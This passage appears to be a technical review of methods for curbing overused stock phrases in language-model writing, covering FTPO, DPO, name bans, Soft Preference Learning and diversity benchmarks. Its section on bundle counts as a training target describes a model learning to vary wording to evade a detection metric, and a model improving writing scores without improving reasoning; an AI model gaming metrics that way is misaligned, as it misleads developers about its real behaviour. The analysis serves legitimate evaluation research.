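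The training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), avoids this delay. Each training example contains the text before a banned phrase, the phrase's first token, and several acceptable alternatives to that token. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the alternatives' scores relative to the rejected token's until they lead by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, to keep the rest of the model's language much the same.

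The researchers also trained Gemma with DPO on the same examples. The table shows the results for lists of 2,000 and 8,000 items:

| | Listed items removed | Writing quality | Lexical variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 items | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 items | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 items | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 items | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

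FTPO removed most of the listed items without increasing lexical variety. This doesn't prove that other stock phrases replaced them, because the variety score combines measures like distinct-n and the type-token ratio, which barely change when a phrase is repeated. For the same reason, the score might not reflect a real improvement. The removal figures also combine phrases with single words, which make up half of the 2,000-item list in the published settings.

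DPO reduced variety by up to a quarter, even though it was used here to remove overused language. But the examples were unusual single-token ones, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary preference tuning.

The percentage removed is also a questionable target, because models overuse some phrases far more than others. Gemma used "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often as people, so a 90% cut would still leave it about 119 times as common as in human writing. Some models use "not X, but Y" 6.3 times as often as people, so the same cut would take it below the human rate. A better target is for models to use each phrase as often as people do.

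### New favourites

A model that can't use one stock phrase may overuse another. The Antislop software can repeat its search after the first ban to catch new overused phrases, but the published settings for the 2,000-item list add none in later rounds. The researchers found that the FTPO model's new list was more similar to those of human authors than any other model's list was. This is encouraging, but the comparison used phrase rankings, so it doesn't show how often the model uses its new stock phrases.

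*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* measured such displacement for names. Its main measure is the chance that two characters picked at random share a name:

collision rate = Σ *c*(*c* − 1) ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)]

where *c* is the number of characters with a given name and *N* is the number of characters in all. The researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. These are the average collision rates for 19 models:

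| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| From old favourites | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| From other names | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Total | 7.3% | 1.6% |

Use of the old favourites fell by 97%, but the total fell by 78%. The paper's figures show a large net improvement, since the new favourites offset only about a sixth of the fall, although the paper concludes that such bans merely displace the concentration. One drawback was that the models invented more names, so the share of characters in English stories whose names appear in a civil register fell from 52% to 20%.

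The paper also tested a version of Gemma 3 27B trained with FTPO. When this model also received a list of banned names, "Fitzwilliam" became its most common name, with 51 occurrences. Four-word sentence openings are closer to lexical bundles. In English, the FTPO version had half the original concentration of these openings, but the dominant Spanish opening persisted. So training can reduce repetition across stories, though the benefit may not carry over to another language.

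In the most effective method, the model wrote each story with placeholders and proposed five sets of names. A program kept a running count of the names in the model's stories and rejected any set containing one that was already too common. The collision rate fell to 0.4%. Most of that improvement came from asking for several sets, which reduced the rate to 0.8% without the count. But the count addresses repetition across stories, which ordinary preference tuning does not, because whether a name is rejected depends on the model's other stories.

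Phrases are harder to replace than names because a new phrase may require a different sentence. The paper predicts that banning "shimmer" would make "glimmer" more common, but it includes no test of this.

### Changing the distribution instead of a list

Slocum and colleagues propose a change to preference tuning itself. The usual KL penalty combines two terms:

KL penalty = β × cross-entropy − β × entropy

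The cross-entropy term keeps the model close to the reference model, and the entropy term rewards variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, multiplies only the entropy term by a factor τ. At the optimum,

new probability ∝ (probability under ordinary tuning)^(1/τ)

This resembles raising the temperature, but it applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. In the earlier example, a 55% preference raised a phrase from 50% to 88%. With τ at 2, it would reach only 73%.

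Increasing variety can make the phrase that raters prefer more common. If the reference model used it 10% of the time, ordinary tuning would raise its share to 45%, and a τ of 2 would raise it to 48%. The method makes the two options more equal, so it raises the preferred phrase's share when that share is below 50%.

Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model this way and compared it with a DPO model at various temperatures. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety on all nine pairs of measures they plotted. It also avoided the nonsense words that DPO produced at high temperatures. But they measured variety only among 16 answers to each prompt. In theory, the method should also make stock openings less dominant, though much of the added variety could come from names and plots.

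Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, switch between a base model and its tuned version within a single answer. Under their best rule, the tuned model writes the next token if its top choice is punctuation or formatting, or if any option has a probability above a set threshold. The base model writes all other tokens, so raising the threshold gives it more of the text.

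Four annotators judged the combined system's answers more diverse than the tuned model's in 79% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 64% on another. They also rated the combined system's answers higher in quality. All the diversity tests compared different answers to the same prompt.

Switching at random scored about as well as the best rule on variety of wording, but worse on variety of meaning. Random disruption would probably break up lexical bundles too, so a lower bundle count could mean only that the text is less coherent. Another rule in the paper assigns function words to the tuned model, which could preserve a phrase frame like "in the * of" and vary only the word in the slot.

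*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* aims for the human level of variety instead of the highest possible level. Its measure is

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match ÷ chance that two human answers match

A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on only a few examples could move a model further from the human level, and one model's ratio rose to 2.2 before it fell. On programming problems, where the measure was the similarity of programs, two models started out too varied and two not varied enough, and all four moved closer to the human level.

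The paper also proves that

|model's chance of a match − human chance of a match| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore have about the right amount of variety. But the bound is of little use for long prose, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5. This puts the bound at 2.2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

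These experiments did not count phrases and compared only answers to the same prompt. But a model that matched human writers on every prompt would also repeat phrases across prompts as often as those writers do. Training such a model would require demonstrations written by people rather than chatbots.

### The same function in other words

A ban can remove a phrase without changing what the model tends to do with it. These invented counts, per million words, show three ways of telling the reader that something matters:

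| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| "It is important to note that" | 100 | 0 |
| "Keep in mind that" | 10 | 45 |
| "It is worth remembering that" | 5 | 60 |
| Total | 115 | 105 |

If the list contained only the first phrase, a researcher would report complete success, but a functional classification would show a fall of just 9%. GPT-6-sol's revisions showed the same problem on a smaller scale, when "rather than" became rarer and "X, not Y" more common. The change in the invented example still has some value, because the effective number of wordings rises from 1.6 to 2.0. Readers tired of the one phrase would benefit, though they would still be told what matters nearly as often.

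Fixed lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 recent models 112 writing tasks, such as emails and essays, up to ten times each. In every kind of writing, the typical model used "delve", "tapestry" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than people did. A researcher who counted only these markers would miss the repetition that remained. Many models still opened their answers to a task with the same five words. On a scale from 0 for no repetition to 100 for identical openings every time, they scored between 25 and 91. These scores have no human baseline, and some of the tasks invite a standard opening.

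Vocabulary measures would have been misleading too. All 18 models, including Mistral Large, which repeated its openings most, had more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every kind of writing.

### Bundle counts as a training target

A bundle count is useful as a diagnostic partly because developers don't usually train models to lower it. If they did, a low count could mean either that the model had lost the habit or that it had learned to vary the wording enough to avoid detection. Suppose a model uses one phrase 160 times per million words, and a phrase must occur at least 20 times per million to count as a bundle. If training splits those uses evenly among nine variants, each occurs about 18 times per million words. None of them counts as a bundle, although the model makes the same point just as often.

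*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for research papers written by AI. It introduces six measures of poor scientific writing, including the share of sentences that mostly repeat eight-word sequences from earlier sections. When told to revise papers with these flaws in mind, a language model improved the scores but not the reasoning, and it overcorrected. A system that checked each edit against the experiment's records did much better. The study used instructions, not training, but training against a score could create the same incentive.

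A bundle penalty would also make it harder to learn about a reward model from overused phrases. If raters' preferences add 0.44 to the reward for a phrase and the penalty subtracts 0.44, the two cancel and tuning no longer favours the phrase. Someone who studied only the finished model might conclude that raters had never favoured it. Debiasing the reward model would also hide their preference.

Developers who penalise stock phrases in training could leave some unpenalised as a check. They could sort a model's overused phrases by function, penalise half of each class, and then count both halves in answers to new prompts. If the unpenalised half also became rarer, training would probably have changed the underlying habit. If it became more common, the model would be replacing one stock phrase with another. Developers should also extract a new list from the trained model's answers, since the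 replacements may not be on the old one.
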